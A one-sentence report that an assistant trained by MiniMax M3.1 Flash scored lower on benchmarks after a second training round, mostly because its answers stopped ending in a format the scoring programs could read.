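The assistant trained by MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored lower on benchmarks after the second round, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in a format the scoring programs could read.
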